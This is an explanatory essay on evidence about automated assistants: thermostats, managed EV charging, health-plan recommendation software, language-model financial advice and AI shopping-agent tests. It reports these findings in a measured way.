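A phone app also makes it easier to turn up the heating. Someone who can do it from bed will probably do it more often. The 1.70% rise in gas use, if it was real, may therefore have come from users choosing to be warmer, which could have left them better off. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the researchers had no record of the temperatures that people with ordinary thermostats chose.

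Some overrides are mistakes. A person may set the air conditioner to 62 degrees because they think the room will reach 72 sooner. If they then go out and forget about it, they pay for cooling that nobody wanted. On Ecobee thermostats, an override normally ends at the next scheduled change, which limits the waste.

Conditions just before an override can help distinguish the two. In data from 2018, before Eco+ existed, Blonz and colleagues found that the gap between the actual and the usual temperature rose quickly in the minutes before people overrode their thermostats. Some had apparently just come home to a warm house, and others had been in while it heated up. Both look like responses to discomfort. The Ontario experiment gives little reason to think users would have been better off without the right to override, and most of the savings remained despite the overrides.

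### How drivers charge without help

Charging a car should suit an assistant even better than cooling a house, because drivers rarely care when the car charges as long as the battery is ready in time. *The Untapped Potential of Smart Charging* (Gupta, Vreeland and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,195 Rivian electric vehicles using records from 2023. The vehicles stayed plugged in at home for an average of about 11 hours at a time and charged for about half of that time. Yet 72% of home charging began as soon as the driver plugged in, and about 31% of sessions began between 4 and 9 pm, when electricity tends to be expensive. Drivers scheduled the charging in fewer than 26% of sessions.

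For drivers with time-of-use prices, Gupta and colleagues calculated what the same charging would have cost at the cheapest hours before each driver unplugged. The average saving was about $140 a year and the median was $100, or 27 to 38 cents a day, which is again worth about a minute of attention. The calculation somewhat overstates what software could save, because it uses the actual unplugging times, which software would have to guess or ask for, and includes the gain from switching to a special tariff for electric cars where one exists. Even so, about one session in six would have cost more. All the researchers work for Rivian, which has a commercial interest in its cars' features.

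British drivers seem to need less help. The UK government's *Electric vehicle smart charging* reports that 70% to 90% of domestic users "smart charge to some extent", mostly overnight. A driver who only sometimes sets a timer would probably meet that loose standard. Still, an assistant can't save much for someone who already charges overnight.

Electric car drivers think about when to charge if they can gain enough money by it. *Show Me the Money!* reports an experiment that used payments and appeals to encourage owners to charge at different times. Owners responded strongly to the payments but not measurably to the appeals. When the payments ended, they went back to their old charging times, as one would expect if they had understood the choice all along and judged that it usually wasn't worth the effort.

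### Letting the electricity supplier's software charge the car

Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Charge*, evaluated Intelligent Octopus Go, a British tariff from the supplier Octopus Energy that hands this choice over completely. According to Octopus Energy's *Half a million Brits ditch pump pain by charging their car*, drivers plug in and choose when they need the car to be ready. The software then decides when to charge it based on wholesale electricity prices, and the driver can override that decision.

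The researchers again randomized the offer. Their registered plan, *Price Sensitivity and the Welfare Impacts of Managed Charging* (Simpson, Metcalfe and Schein, 2024), covered 13,233 Octopus customers with electric cars. A control group of 2,205 received no email. The others received one encouraging them to switch and offering £0, £5 or £50 a month. One group would get its £50 only if its members never overrode the software. Evison (2025) adds in *AI-managed EV charging 'could save £650' on bills* that the payments lasted three months and that no participant had been on a smart tariff before.

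Metcalfe and colleagues found that the tariff cut household electricity demand at peak hours by 42%. Households used as much electricity as before, but shifted all of that demand to cheaper hours with lower carbon emissions. The 42% applies to households that joined, since the researchers planned to use the random offers to estimate the tariff's effect on customers who switched because of an offer.

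Drivers rarely overrode the software that managed their EV charging. *Forecasting the future of energy demand* (Centre for Net Zero, 2025) reports that manual overrides accounted for 2.3% of electricity consumption, and *AI-managed EV charging could dramatically cut energy bills* (Middleton, 2025) reports that more than half of households never overrode the software. The share of electricity can understate how much an override mattered to the driver, because a quick top-up before an unexpected trip uses little electricity. Paying one group not to override will also have lowered the rate somewhat.

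Middleton puts the average saving in the trial at about £340 a year. The £650 in the headlines is the saving for a driver who switches from a standard flat tariff.

Some of the £340 may come from the low overnight price rather than the software's decisions. The registered plan lists a price of 7.5p per kilowatt-hour from 11:30 pm to 5:30 am and about 30p the rest of the day. A car that needs 30 kilowatt-hours therefore costs £9 to charge at dinner time and £2.25 overnight, and a driver with the same prices and a simple timer would save the same £6.75. The software also picks the cheapest moments on the wholesale market, which no driver could do by hand, but this lowers the supplier's costs first. Customers benefit to the extent that Octopus passes the saving on, for instance through a low overnight price. Metcalfe and colleagues compare the tariff with real-time pricing without AI, not with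 a timer. They conclude from their theoretical model and the low rate of overrides that the AI tariff was probably more efficient.

A few failures could also wipe out a saving of £340 a year. If the car were short of charge one morning a month and the driver paid £30 for a taxi each time, the driver would be worse off. The rate of overrides was low, and 85% of those who switched stayed for the whole 12 months, which suggests that such failures were rare.

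The researchers have close ties to the supplier. The registration lists the investigators at Centre for Net Zero, where Metcalfe is chief economist. Octopus Energy founded this research institute, as J-PAL's *EV-Flex* notes. The institute describes itself as a non-profit that operates autonomously. Registering the trial in advance left the researchers less room to choose a flattering outcome, though the peak period is 4:30 to 8:30 pm in the published results and was 4 to 8 pm in the plan. Metcalfe also co-wrote the Californian study that found no savings from smart thermostats, so there is no obvious pattern of findings in favour of automation.

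### An offer that few drivers accepted

The 42% fall was among people who joined, so an electricity company can't use it to predict the effect of offering the same service to everyone. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) set out to measure that effect in *If you build it, they may not come*. They worked with Peninsula Clean Energy, a non-profit electricity provider just south of San Francisco, and randomly assigned almost all of its known electric-car owners to different offers. The experiment covered 12,174 households after they excluded homes with solar panels.

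Some of these households received an email inviting them to let an app manage their charging for $0, $5, $20 or $40 a month, paid to them. Those that joined linked their car to the app and told it when the car had to be ready. Each time they plugged in at home, they could let the app schedule the charging or decline, and they received the monthly payment either way.

Only 1.0% of households enrolled with no payment, and 4.6% enrolled when offered $40 a month, about 15% of a typical electricity bill. About a fifth of those who enrolled never let the app manage a charging session, though they were still paid.

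Burlig and colleagues detected no effect on total electricity use across all the households that received an offer, and they could rule out a fall of more than 1.4%. Moving charging to other hours needn't change the total, so they also checked each hour of the day separately. Use may have dipped slightly between midnight and 4 am, but they could rule out a drop of more than 0.05 kilowatt-hours in any hour, about 5% of average use.

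The app did seem to work when drivers used it. Burlig and colleagues compared charging sessions within the same households and found that unmanaged sessions increased electricity use between 4 and 9 pm, when electricity is expensive, but managed sessions did not. They treat this comparison with caution because drivers chose which sessions the app managed. A driver might have used it only on evenings when they had no plans to go out again.

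The people who enrolled also had less to gain than most, because many already managed when they charged their cars. Before the experiment, they used more electricity after midnight and less in the early evening than those who declined. Depending on the payment, 68% to 85% of them were on a special tariff for electric cars, compared with about 40% of those who declined.

Several differences could explain why the British tariff moved so much more electricity per user. The British drivers had not been on a smart tariff before, while everyone in the Californian experiment already paid time-of-use prices. British drivers also saved money by charging at night, whereas the Californian payment didn't depend on using the service. The British software managed charging unless the driver overrode it, while Californian drivers had to activate the service. That made the Californian arrangement more like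 approval, and it required a little attention at every plug-in. The two experiments can't separate these explanations, because the programmes differed in all these ways at once.

### The effect on users and the effect of an offer

The results conflict much less once the effect on people who use an assistant is separated from the effect of offering it. If an offer changes nothing for those who turn it down, then

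effect of the offer = share who accept because of it × average effect on them

In Ontario, 28% of invited households activated the price feature, and their air conditioners ran 44 minutes less during expensive hours, which averages about 12 minutes across all invited households. In the British trial, Middleton reports that a simple email increased adoption of the tariff by 3.4%. If this means 3.4 extra customers for every hundred emailed, a 42% fall among those who joined becomes a fall of roughly 1.4% across everyone emailed. Burlig and colleagues describe the British enrolment as similar to their own.

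| Experiment | Share who took up the offer | Effect on users | Effect averaged over everyone offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostats in Ontario (Blonz and colleagues) | 28% | 44 minutes less cooling at expensive hours | About 12 minutes |
| Car charging in Britain (Metcalfe and colleagues) | About 3.4% | 42% less electricity at peak hours | About 1.4% |
| Car charging in California (Burlig and colleagues) | 1.0% to 4.6% | No charging at expensive hours when active | Too small to detect |

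The last column matters to an electricity company because it wants to avoid overloading local power lines. Burlig and colleagues simulated managed charging and found that if a quarter of households added a fast home charger, 4.6% enrolment would prevent overloads on only 9% of the lines they studied, even if the software scheduled every session perfectly. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that cheap night prices can also create a new peak in demand, because many cars may start charging at once.

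The effect on users is more relevant to a driver deciding whether to join, because low enrolment elsewhere doesn't make the service any worse for the people who use it. But the driver's current charging habits and tariff may differ from those of the average user in a trial. A driver who plugs in at six in the evening and pays 30p per kilowatt-hour can expect to save a good deal, while one who already charges at night on a cheap tariff can expect to save very little.

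Small stakes can explain why a driver doesn't think about charging times every evening, but they are a poor explanation for not signing up once. Suppose joining the British tariff takes half an hour, worth £9 at £18 an hour. The average saving would cover that in about ten days. Some drivers may never have read the email. Others may have doubted the promised saving, or not wanted to share data about their car or give up control of its charging. Burlig and colleagues found that, without a monthly payment, people were about half as likely to accept managed charging as to accept an app that only monitored their car, so worries about data can't be the whole reason.

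People who join seldom leave, and only five households actively dropped out of managed charging in the Californian experiment. Burlig and colleagues suggest that regulators could require owners to register fast home chargers and then make managed charging the default. Enrolment would almost certainly rise, because people who fail to join a voluntary programme through inattention would stay enrolled for the same reason. But it would be harder to tell from enrolment whether they were better off.

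## Does better information lead to better choices of insurance and investments?

Few people would spend a minute a day to save 25 cents, but the wrong health plan can cost hundreds of dollars a year. If someone's time is worth 30 cents a minute, saving $500 would justify spending nearly 28 hours comparing plans, and it should take far less. People who overpay by that much probably either don't know what each plan would cost them or weigh the costs badly. Software can supply the missing facts. It can also suggest how much weight to give each fact, but that advice is harder to check.

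### What people overpay when they choose alone

American health plans usually charge a premium, which the holder pays whether ill or healthy. Many also have a deductible, the amount the holder pays for treatment each year before the insurer contributes. In an invented example, a plan with a $500 deductible costs $700 a year more in premiums than an otherwise identical plan with a $1,000 deductible. The lower deductible can save the holder at most $500 a year, so the plan is dominated, meaning that it leaves the holder worse off than the other plan in any year, here by at least $200.

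Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of an American firm whose health plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split the cost of treatment. A high-deductible plan dominated nearly every plan with a lower deductible, meaning it cost employees less overall however much care they needed, yet most chose a dominated plan. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the low-deductible one at about half of firms. Choosing it typically saves over $500 a year, often with no extra financial risk. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) notes that many employees also pass up employer contributions to their retirement savings.

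Older Americans face a harder choice when they buy cover for prescription drugs. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65, leaves this cover to private insurers, so members who want it have to pick a plan. In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2011) found that the typical member could choose from over 40 plans, and that the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive was about as large as the average cost. They argued that most members passed up large savings, partly because they paid more attention to premiums than to out-of-pocket costs, the share of the bill they would pay themselves.

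Members of Medicare drug plans can change plans every autumn, but *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports that about 10% do. Last year's best plan may not be the best now, because prices and prescriptions change. In the paper's experiment, people who switched after using an online tool cut their expected costs by $485 to $595 a year. People who don't switch probably have less to gain on average, but some must be losing similar amounts. *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans* lists several likely reasons for staying, including too much information, paperwork and low trust. Staying also spares people from having to choose.

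### Are these choices mistakes?

Some Medicare members may have had good reasons to choose a more expensive drug plan, such as a more convenient pharmacy. In a comment on *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) found that 79% of members' choices from 2006 to 2010 satisfied the basic axioms of consumer theory, assuming that the members were fully informed. This roughly means that some consistent set of preferences could explain those choices.

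Abaluck and Gruber (2016) replied that such tests are too conservative to detect many mistakes. Suppose a plan costs $400 more than another and has a slightly better quality rating. Someone could value the better rating at $400, so everyone who picks the plan passes the test, including those who never looked at the rating.

The objection does little to weaken the evidence on employees, because their plans differed only financially. It matters more for Medicare drug plans, where cutting a member's expected cost by a dollar doesn't always make them a dollar better off. But passing the test doesn't show that someone chose well either, because most people aren't fully informed.

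### Pricing every plan for one person

Someone who takes four or five prescription drugs and is choosing among 22 plans would have to look up about a hundred prices, then add each plan's premium and allow for its deductible. Few people would do this by hand, but software can do it in seconds. The tool that Bundorf and colleagues tested imported each person's prescriptions from their medical records and applied each plan's prices and coverage rules, which insurers report to the government every year. People could correct the list, but the tool priced only the drugs on it, so it did not account for illnesses that might begin later.

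Picwell, an American technology company, also makes software that tries to predict such costs. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The software first uses a customer's age, sex and prescriptions to place them in a group with similar expected medical spending, based on the records of about 1.2 million people. It then applies each plan's rules to the medical bills of everyone in that group to calculate the plan's average out-of-pocket cost and a range around it.

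Finally, the software adds a penalty for risk:

risk penalty = certainty equivalent − (premium + average out-of-pocket cost)

The certainty equivalent is the fixed sum that the customer would find just as bad as the plan's uncertain cost. Suppose a plan has no premium and its holder has an equal chance of paying nothing or $4,000. The average cost is $2,000, but at the level of risk aversion Picwell assumed, the certainty equivalent is about $2,730. The difference, about $730, is the risk penalty. A plan that always cost $2,500 would get a better score.

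The average cost is information that most customers couldn't work out for themselves. The penalty also depends on how much customers dislike risk, which they know better than Picwell does. Picwell usually asks them, but it wasn't allowed to in the marketplace that Gruber and colleagues studied, so it assumed that everyone disliked risk equally.

### A randomized trial with Medicare drug plans

Bundorf and colleagues ran their trial in late 2016 with patients of the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, a large group of doctors in California. They randomly divided 1,185 people into three groups:

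- The control group got a reminder that they could change plans and links to public resources, such as Medicare's own plan finder.
- The information group saw a list of plans with a personal cost estimate for each and the government's quality rating, from one to five stars.
- The expert group saw the same list with a score out of 100 for each plan, and the three highest-scoring plans carried the label "recommended for you".

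| Outcome | Control group | Change with information | Change with information and expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plans | 28% | +1 percentage point | +8 percentage points |
| Average fall in expected cost | $112 | About $50 more | $94 more |
| Very satisfied with the process | 39% | +6 percentage points | +8 percentage points |

Only the expert version clearly changed what people chose. The effects of information alone on switching and cost were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. About a fifth of the people offered each version never opened it. Among those who opened the expert version, it cut expected costs by about $116.

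The tool didn't save time. In the control group, 75% of people spent more than an hour choosing, and the expert version raised that share by 8 percentage points. Even if everyone had spent an extra hour, worth $18 at the rate used earlier, the $94 would have more than covered it. People seem willing to spend more time choosing when they can see that it helps.

### Facts and judgement in the same score

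The expert score combined only the cost estimate and the star rating, so all it added to the list was a judgment about how many dollars a star is worth.

Bundorf and colleagues separate two effects of advice. "Learning" changes what people believe about the plans, and "interpretation" changes how much they value each feature. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how much they would pay for a better rating or a familiar brand. These amounts differed between the control group and the information group, which suggests that people had been wrong about what the plans offered. The amounts differed again in the group that also saw the score. In the published version of the study, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice* (2024), people with the score would pay 14% less for the most popular brand than people with information alone, and 37% less for an extra star in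 a plan's rating.

The information group's list was also sorted by score, although the score was hidden. Those people therefore received part of the recommendation without knowing it, so the comparison may understate how much a complete recommendation changes choices.

Whether the change in weights is an improvement depends on why people valued the brand. Some may have assumed that a well-known insurer covers more drugs, in which case caring less about the name helps them. Others may have had their claims handled badly by a cheaper company. Bundorf and colleagues estimate that people who choose like the control group lose an average of $82 a year, but this estimate treats the expert group's preferences as correct. A tool could instead learn its weights from what similar people bought, but the researchers warn that it would then copy those people's mistakes.

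Other studies offer mixed evidence on whether information alone is enough to change people's choices. Bundorf and colleagues cite an experiment by Kling and others in which people changed their choice of drug plan after receiving a letter with personalized information, all of it already available on a public website. But *Benefit Design and Consumer Information* (2026) reports a limited effect in a randomized trial that gave people tailored information about the cost of primary care clinics.

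### Who used the tool

Bundorf and colleagues invited 29,451 patients and offered a $50 gift certificate for taking part, but only 4% joined. Participants were younger and richer than the rest, more likely to be white, and more used to looking at their medical records online. The researchers estimate that, even without any help, the participants who opened the tool would have been 17 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who didn't.

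They also predicted how everyone they had invited would have responded, and estimated that the tool's effect on switching would have been 3 to 4 percentage points larger among people who did not take part than among those who did. These predictions come from a small sample, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the tool works equally well for everyone. Still, the pattern resembles the Californian charging experiment, in which many of the drivers who enrolled were already charging when electricity was cheap.

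### Giving the software to insurance agents

Customers don't need to seek out a tool if the person advising them already uses it. Gruber and colleagues studied a large private marketplace where retirees choose Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the standard public insurance. Each customer spoke by phone to a randomly assigned agent. The agents' bonuses didn't depend on which Medicare Advantage plan the customer chose, so they had little reason to push an expensive one. Few agents consistently used Picwell's software in 2015. By 2017 the marketplace had built the software into its system and required agents to request a recommendation for every customer.

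In 2015, even with an agent's help, the average customer ended up with a plan whose expected cost was $1,261 a year more than that of the cheapest plan available. A dollar of premium affected the choice about 6.5 times as much as a dollar of expected out-of-pocket cost. In 2017 the two counted almost equally, and the average extra cost had fallen to $895. Part of the fall came from changes in the plans on offer, and after adjusting for those, Gruber and colleagues estimated the improvement at $278 a year. Calls also became about 12 minutes shorter, saving the customer time worth about $3.50.

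Agents weighed the software's score against factors it left out. One was a preference for being treated at Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own network of doctors and hospitals. Many customers still chose Kaiser in 2017, but mostly when the extra cost was moderate. Among customers who stood to lose more than $1,000 by choosing it, the share who did so fell from 61% to 25%. Agents also gave at least as much weight as before to the number of doctors a plan covered, another factor missing from the score.

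These figures probably overstate the software's benefit somewhat. Gruber and colleagues measured the excess cost with Picwell's predictions, so an agent who followed the software would appear to improve even where its predictions were wrong. All four researchers own a stake in Picwell. The marketplace also introduced the software everywhere at once, so they could only compare results between years.

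Customers' later behavior is better evidence because it doesn't rely on the predictions. Of those who enrolled in the plan with the top score in 2017, 3.2% switched the next year, compared with 8.4% of those in plans scoring below 75. People who follow recommendations may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also compared customers who were randomly assigned to different agents. Those assigned to an agent whose clients ended up in higher-scoring plans were less likely to switch later.

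The software's benefit depended heavily on the agent. In 2015, customers of the best fifth of agents overpaid by $893 on average, and customers of the worst fifth by $1,734. The software saved customers of the worst fifth about $354 a year but had no measurable effect for customers of the best fifth. Gruber and colleagues also found that better choices concentrated sicker customers further in generous plans, which could make those plans more expensive if everyone used such a tool.

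### From robo-advisers to language models

Like the insurance tools, "robo-advisers" apply a fixed procedure, in their case to build and manage an investment portfolio automatically. Suppose an investor wants half their money in stocks and puts $5,000 each into stocks and bonds. If stocks rise by 20%, they make up almost 55% of the portfolio. A robo-adviser can sell $500 of stocks and buy bonds to restore the balance, without taking any of the investor's time. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), among other research, as evidence that these services can help people make better financial decisions.

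Choukhmane and colleagues studied financial advice from language models. Nearly half of the people they surveyed had asked a language model for such advice in the previous three months. Language models have no fixed formula for giving this advice, and their answers depend on what the person writes. The researchers therefore asked about 1,000 American adults to write three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest.

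They then simulated the lives of 1,000 people who follow the model's advice from age 22 until they die at 90. For each year of a simulated life, they

1. picked prompts written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status;
2. replaced any personal figures in them with those of the simulated person;
3. sent the prompts to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model;
4. had another model turn the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest; and
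5. drew random changes in income, employment and investment returns to set up the next year.

In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 with no savings asks how to start investing. The advice translates into spending $22,847 and saving $6,633, of which $5,633 goes into a broad stock fund.

### How good the advice was

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save. According to this theory, people should keep their spending fairly steady by saving while they work and drawing on their savings when they retire or lose a job. They should also usually hold fewer stocks as they get older.

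The advice would move most people closer to this. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, while more than 99% of the simulated people did at some point, mostly through diversified funds. In every age group, over 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Almost everyone following the model's advice had a substantial reserve by age 30.

The model's advice on when to spend savings was much worse. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income and spending both fell by about half, even though many had set money aside for this. In retirement, the model nearly always had them withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year, a common rule of thumb that is too cautious according to the theory. To explain this advice as a rational plan, the researchers had to assume that people value next year's spending about 4% more than this year's, whereas economists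 normally assume that people value it less.

The model also did badly at rebalancing, which robo-advisers do automatically. When a rising market increased the share of stocks in a portfolio, the model's advice left essentially all of the increase in place, whereas real investors reverse about half of it. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest this is because the model usually advised people where to put new savings and gave little advice about money they had already invested.

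This assumes that people follow the model's recommendations, which the study didn't test. Real users can also ask follow-up questions, while the simulated ones started from scratch every year. Nobody had set the model up to promote a worse fund, as a provider might.

### How the prompt changes the advice

GPT-5.2 had much less information about these people than they had about themselves. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. Its advantage came mainly from judgement, because it could apply general principles, such as diversifying and building a reserve, that many of the respondents weren't following. The Medicare tool's cost estimates gave people facts they would have struggled to find, but the judgement in its score was open to dispute.

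To see how much the prompt mattered, Choukhmane and colleagues wrote an "academic" version. It included the person's age, income, account balances and work history, along with assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning. Few people could write such a prompt. With it, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster. Fewer than 9% of the recommended retirement withdrawals stayed within the 4% limit. The model still didn't rebalance portfolios. Because the academic prompt both supplied more facts and named the theory to apply, the comparison can't show which change helped more.

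Ordinary prompts also produced different results for different groups. The researchers gave each group the same simulated incomes and market returns, so the differences could come only from the prompts and the answers to them.

| Whose prompts the simulation used | Difference in wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with low rather than high financial literacy | −4.1% (about $46,000) | Less invested in stocks |
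| People who had not used AI for financial advice rather than those who had | −5.7% (about $100,000) | Lower savings |
| Women rather than men | −4.1% (about $60,000) | Less invested in stocks |

Someone who dislikes risk may reasonably prefer fewer stocks, even if that means less wealth at 60. But a person who doesn't know what to ask will also get the more cautious advice.

For gender, the researchers separated the effect of what people wrote from the effect of how the model treated them by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't mention the writer's gender. The model recommended 0.92 percentage points less in risky assets when a woman had written the prompt, regardless of the label. The label "I am a woman" lowered the recommendation by another 0.54 points, whoever had written the prompt. The model may have reasonably guessed how much risk the person wanted,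 or repeated a stereotype from its training data. Either way, a woman who follows the advice takes less risk than a man who asked the same question, and she has no way of noticing the difference.

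## How well do AI agents shop?

Shoppers often tell an assistant as little as the people in the financial study told GPT-5.2. For example, a shopper might ask for "a good television for under $800" without mentioning their games console, their sunny living room or their discount at a particular shop. An agent buying the television has to find out these details first, and then complete several more steps correctly.

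### The steps of a delegated purchase

1. The agent asks what the shopper needs. If it never asks about the console, it may choose a screen on which games lag.
2. It searches for candidates. It can miss the best offer by searching too narrowly, or because the shop blocks agents, as Amazon did with Muse.
3. It reads the details. The return period or the delivery charge may be on a page it doesn't open.
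4. It compares the candidates. It may give too much weight to a badge, or to whichever television came first.
5. It pays. It can order two sets instead of one, or send the right set to an old address.

People shopping alone make most of these mistakes too, but they start out knowing about the console.

The errors add up quickly. If an agent got each step right 90% of the time, and a mistake at one step didn't affect the others, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. Later steps seldom correct earlier mistakes. An agent choosing from ten televisions can't pick a suitable one if none of them works with the console, however carefully it compares them.

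### A test with a shopper who holds things back

In November 2026 the payments company Visa (2026) published a test that focuses on the first of these steps. Each of 22 AI models from 12 labs made three attempts at 15 shopping scenarios, such as buying a television or a laptop. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) explains that the shopper, also an AI agent, had a list of requirements and volunteered only some of them. In one scenario the shopper mentions a membership with a supplier and a brand that a relative recommended, but the model has to ask about the budget, the video formats the television must support and the games the family plays.

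To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if no product was suitable. A model that made the right choice without uncovering every requirement failed.

The models passed 57.2% of their attempts. Versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse did best, with 82.2% each, and the worst model passed 28.9%. Roberts adds that a Claude agent came third with 76% and an OpenAI agent sixth with 64%. The five models that cost the most to run passed 67.1% of attempts, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%.

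The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of the time, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Visa presents this gap as a sign that good questions matter. They surely do, but the gap is partly a result of the test's rules, because a model that missed a requirement couldn't pass.

Models passed all three attempts at a scenario 34.2% of the time. If every attempt had had the same 57.2% chance, regardless of the model and the scenario, they would have done so about 19% of the time. Some of the failures therefore come from weak models and hard scenarios. But a model that had passed once still often failed when it tried again, so a shopper can't rely much on one good experience.

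### What a failed attempt costs

About 54% of the failed attempts, or 23% of all attempts, ended in a purchase. In some of these, the model may have bought a suitable product without asking enough questions, so at most 23% of all attempts ended in a wrong purchase. In the other failures, about 20% of all attempts, the model bought nothing.

Suppose that choosing a television alone takes two hours, worth $36 at 30 cents a minute, and that talking to an agent takes ten minutes, worth $3. Returning a wrong television costs $80 in time and fees. If the agent buys nothing, the shopper has to choose alone after all. (These figures are invented.) With an average model from Visa's test, the expected cost is

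$3 + 0.23 × $80 + 0.20 × $36 = $28.60

Delegating saves the shopper about $7, even with an agent that fails 43% of the time. With one of the two best models, and the same split between wrong purchases and no purchase, the cost of delegating falls to about $14. The average model no longer saves money once a wrong television costs the shopper more than about $112, as it easily could if the shopper notices the problem only after the return period. The estimate excludes any fee for the agent and the shopper's own mistakes, which nobody measured.

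Visa's published results include no human shoppers, although people can try the test on its website. It is therefore unclear whether a salesperson or a helpful friend would draw out more of the requirements than the models did. The simulated shopper may also have been more patient than a real one, who might give up after six questions.

Visa also sells payment services for AI agents, called Visa Intelligent Commerce, so it has an interest in how much people trust these purchases. That interest could bias the results in either direction, because high scores would encourage people to use agents and low scores would suggest that agents need the kind of support Visa sells.

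The test stops before the agent pays, so the 57% figure doesn't account for duplicate orders or wrong addresses. Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement. Roberts notes that it is still unclear who is liable when an agent makes a rogue purchase.

### When looking costs money

An agent that knows exactly what the shopper wants can still choose badly if it doesn't read enough about the products. For example, a 250-gram bag of coffee at $8 looks cheaper than a 500-gram bag at $12, but it costs $32 a kilo instead of $24. The calculation is easy once the agent has looked up both weights.

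*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, who tested whether agents look up product details. Eight language models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. The researchers varied whether the instructions named the lowest price per weight as the goal or described it more vaguely, and whether each request was free or had a simulated cost of $10.

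| Share of sessions in which the model chose the lowest unit price | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often skipped the package weight. They also often skipped the cents, which the experiment stored separately from the dollars. Real shops don't split prices this way, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field. Models could still skip the weight.

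The 29% is less clearly a sign of bad shopping. Learning the weight of a $12 bag of coffee is not worth $10. If the $10 had been the household's own money, the models that skipped the weight would arguably have been right, and the ones that kept looking under the specific goal would have been wasting it. Under the general rule in *Paying to Know* (2026), an agent that has to pay for product data should buy the most cost-effective fact first and stop when the next one is worth less than its price or isn't worth bothering the user for.

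Reading a page in an ordinary online shop takes an agent very little computing, so the 89% and 94% are probably closer to what a shopper would see. But the provider pays for that computing and may set up a cheap agent to read fewer pages. The user sees only the coffee that arrives, not how many pages the agent read. Adding "lowest price per kilo" to the instruction takes a few seconds and seems a good precaution.

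### What sways an agent's choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied the choice alone, without the searching and questioning. Their mock shop displayed eight products in two rows of four, using Amazon listings in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent saw everything on one page, and the researchers told it to pick something that would suit a typical person. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025.

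Some tests had a single right answer. When one listing was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Mistakes became rarer as the differences grew, which limits the shopper's losses, since missing a 1% discount on a $20 lamp costs 20 cents.

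Most choices involve trade-offs, so the researchers also shuffled the positions at random, added badges at random and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which every product *j* has a score *U* and the chance that the agent picks it is

*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

The score adds up the effects of position, badges, price, rating, reviews and the product's own appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of being chosen by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises them to 2.9 to 9, which is a 24% chance.

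| For a product with a 10% chance of being picked | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance with a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance with a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that would cancel out "Overall Pick" | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Favoured columns | The middle two | The first | The last two |

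All three models favoured products in the top row. If Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to pick the same product in the middle of the top row.

Favoring products for their position is the clearest of these errors, because the researchers assigned positions at random, so a product's place on the page carried no information. A shop's endorsement might indicate quality, so giving it some weight is reasonable, though a 138% higher price is a lot to pay for it. Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the endorsement, but some of the position effect remained. The effect also persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page.

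Wording can change the choice too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. In three-quarters of the cases this made no significant difference. In the rest, the agent chose the product much more often, by up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover when Gemini was buying. The product hadn't changed, so a shopper whose agent switched to it gained nothing from the new text unless the old description had left out something useful.

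### Different models, different baskets

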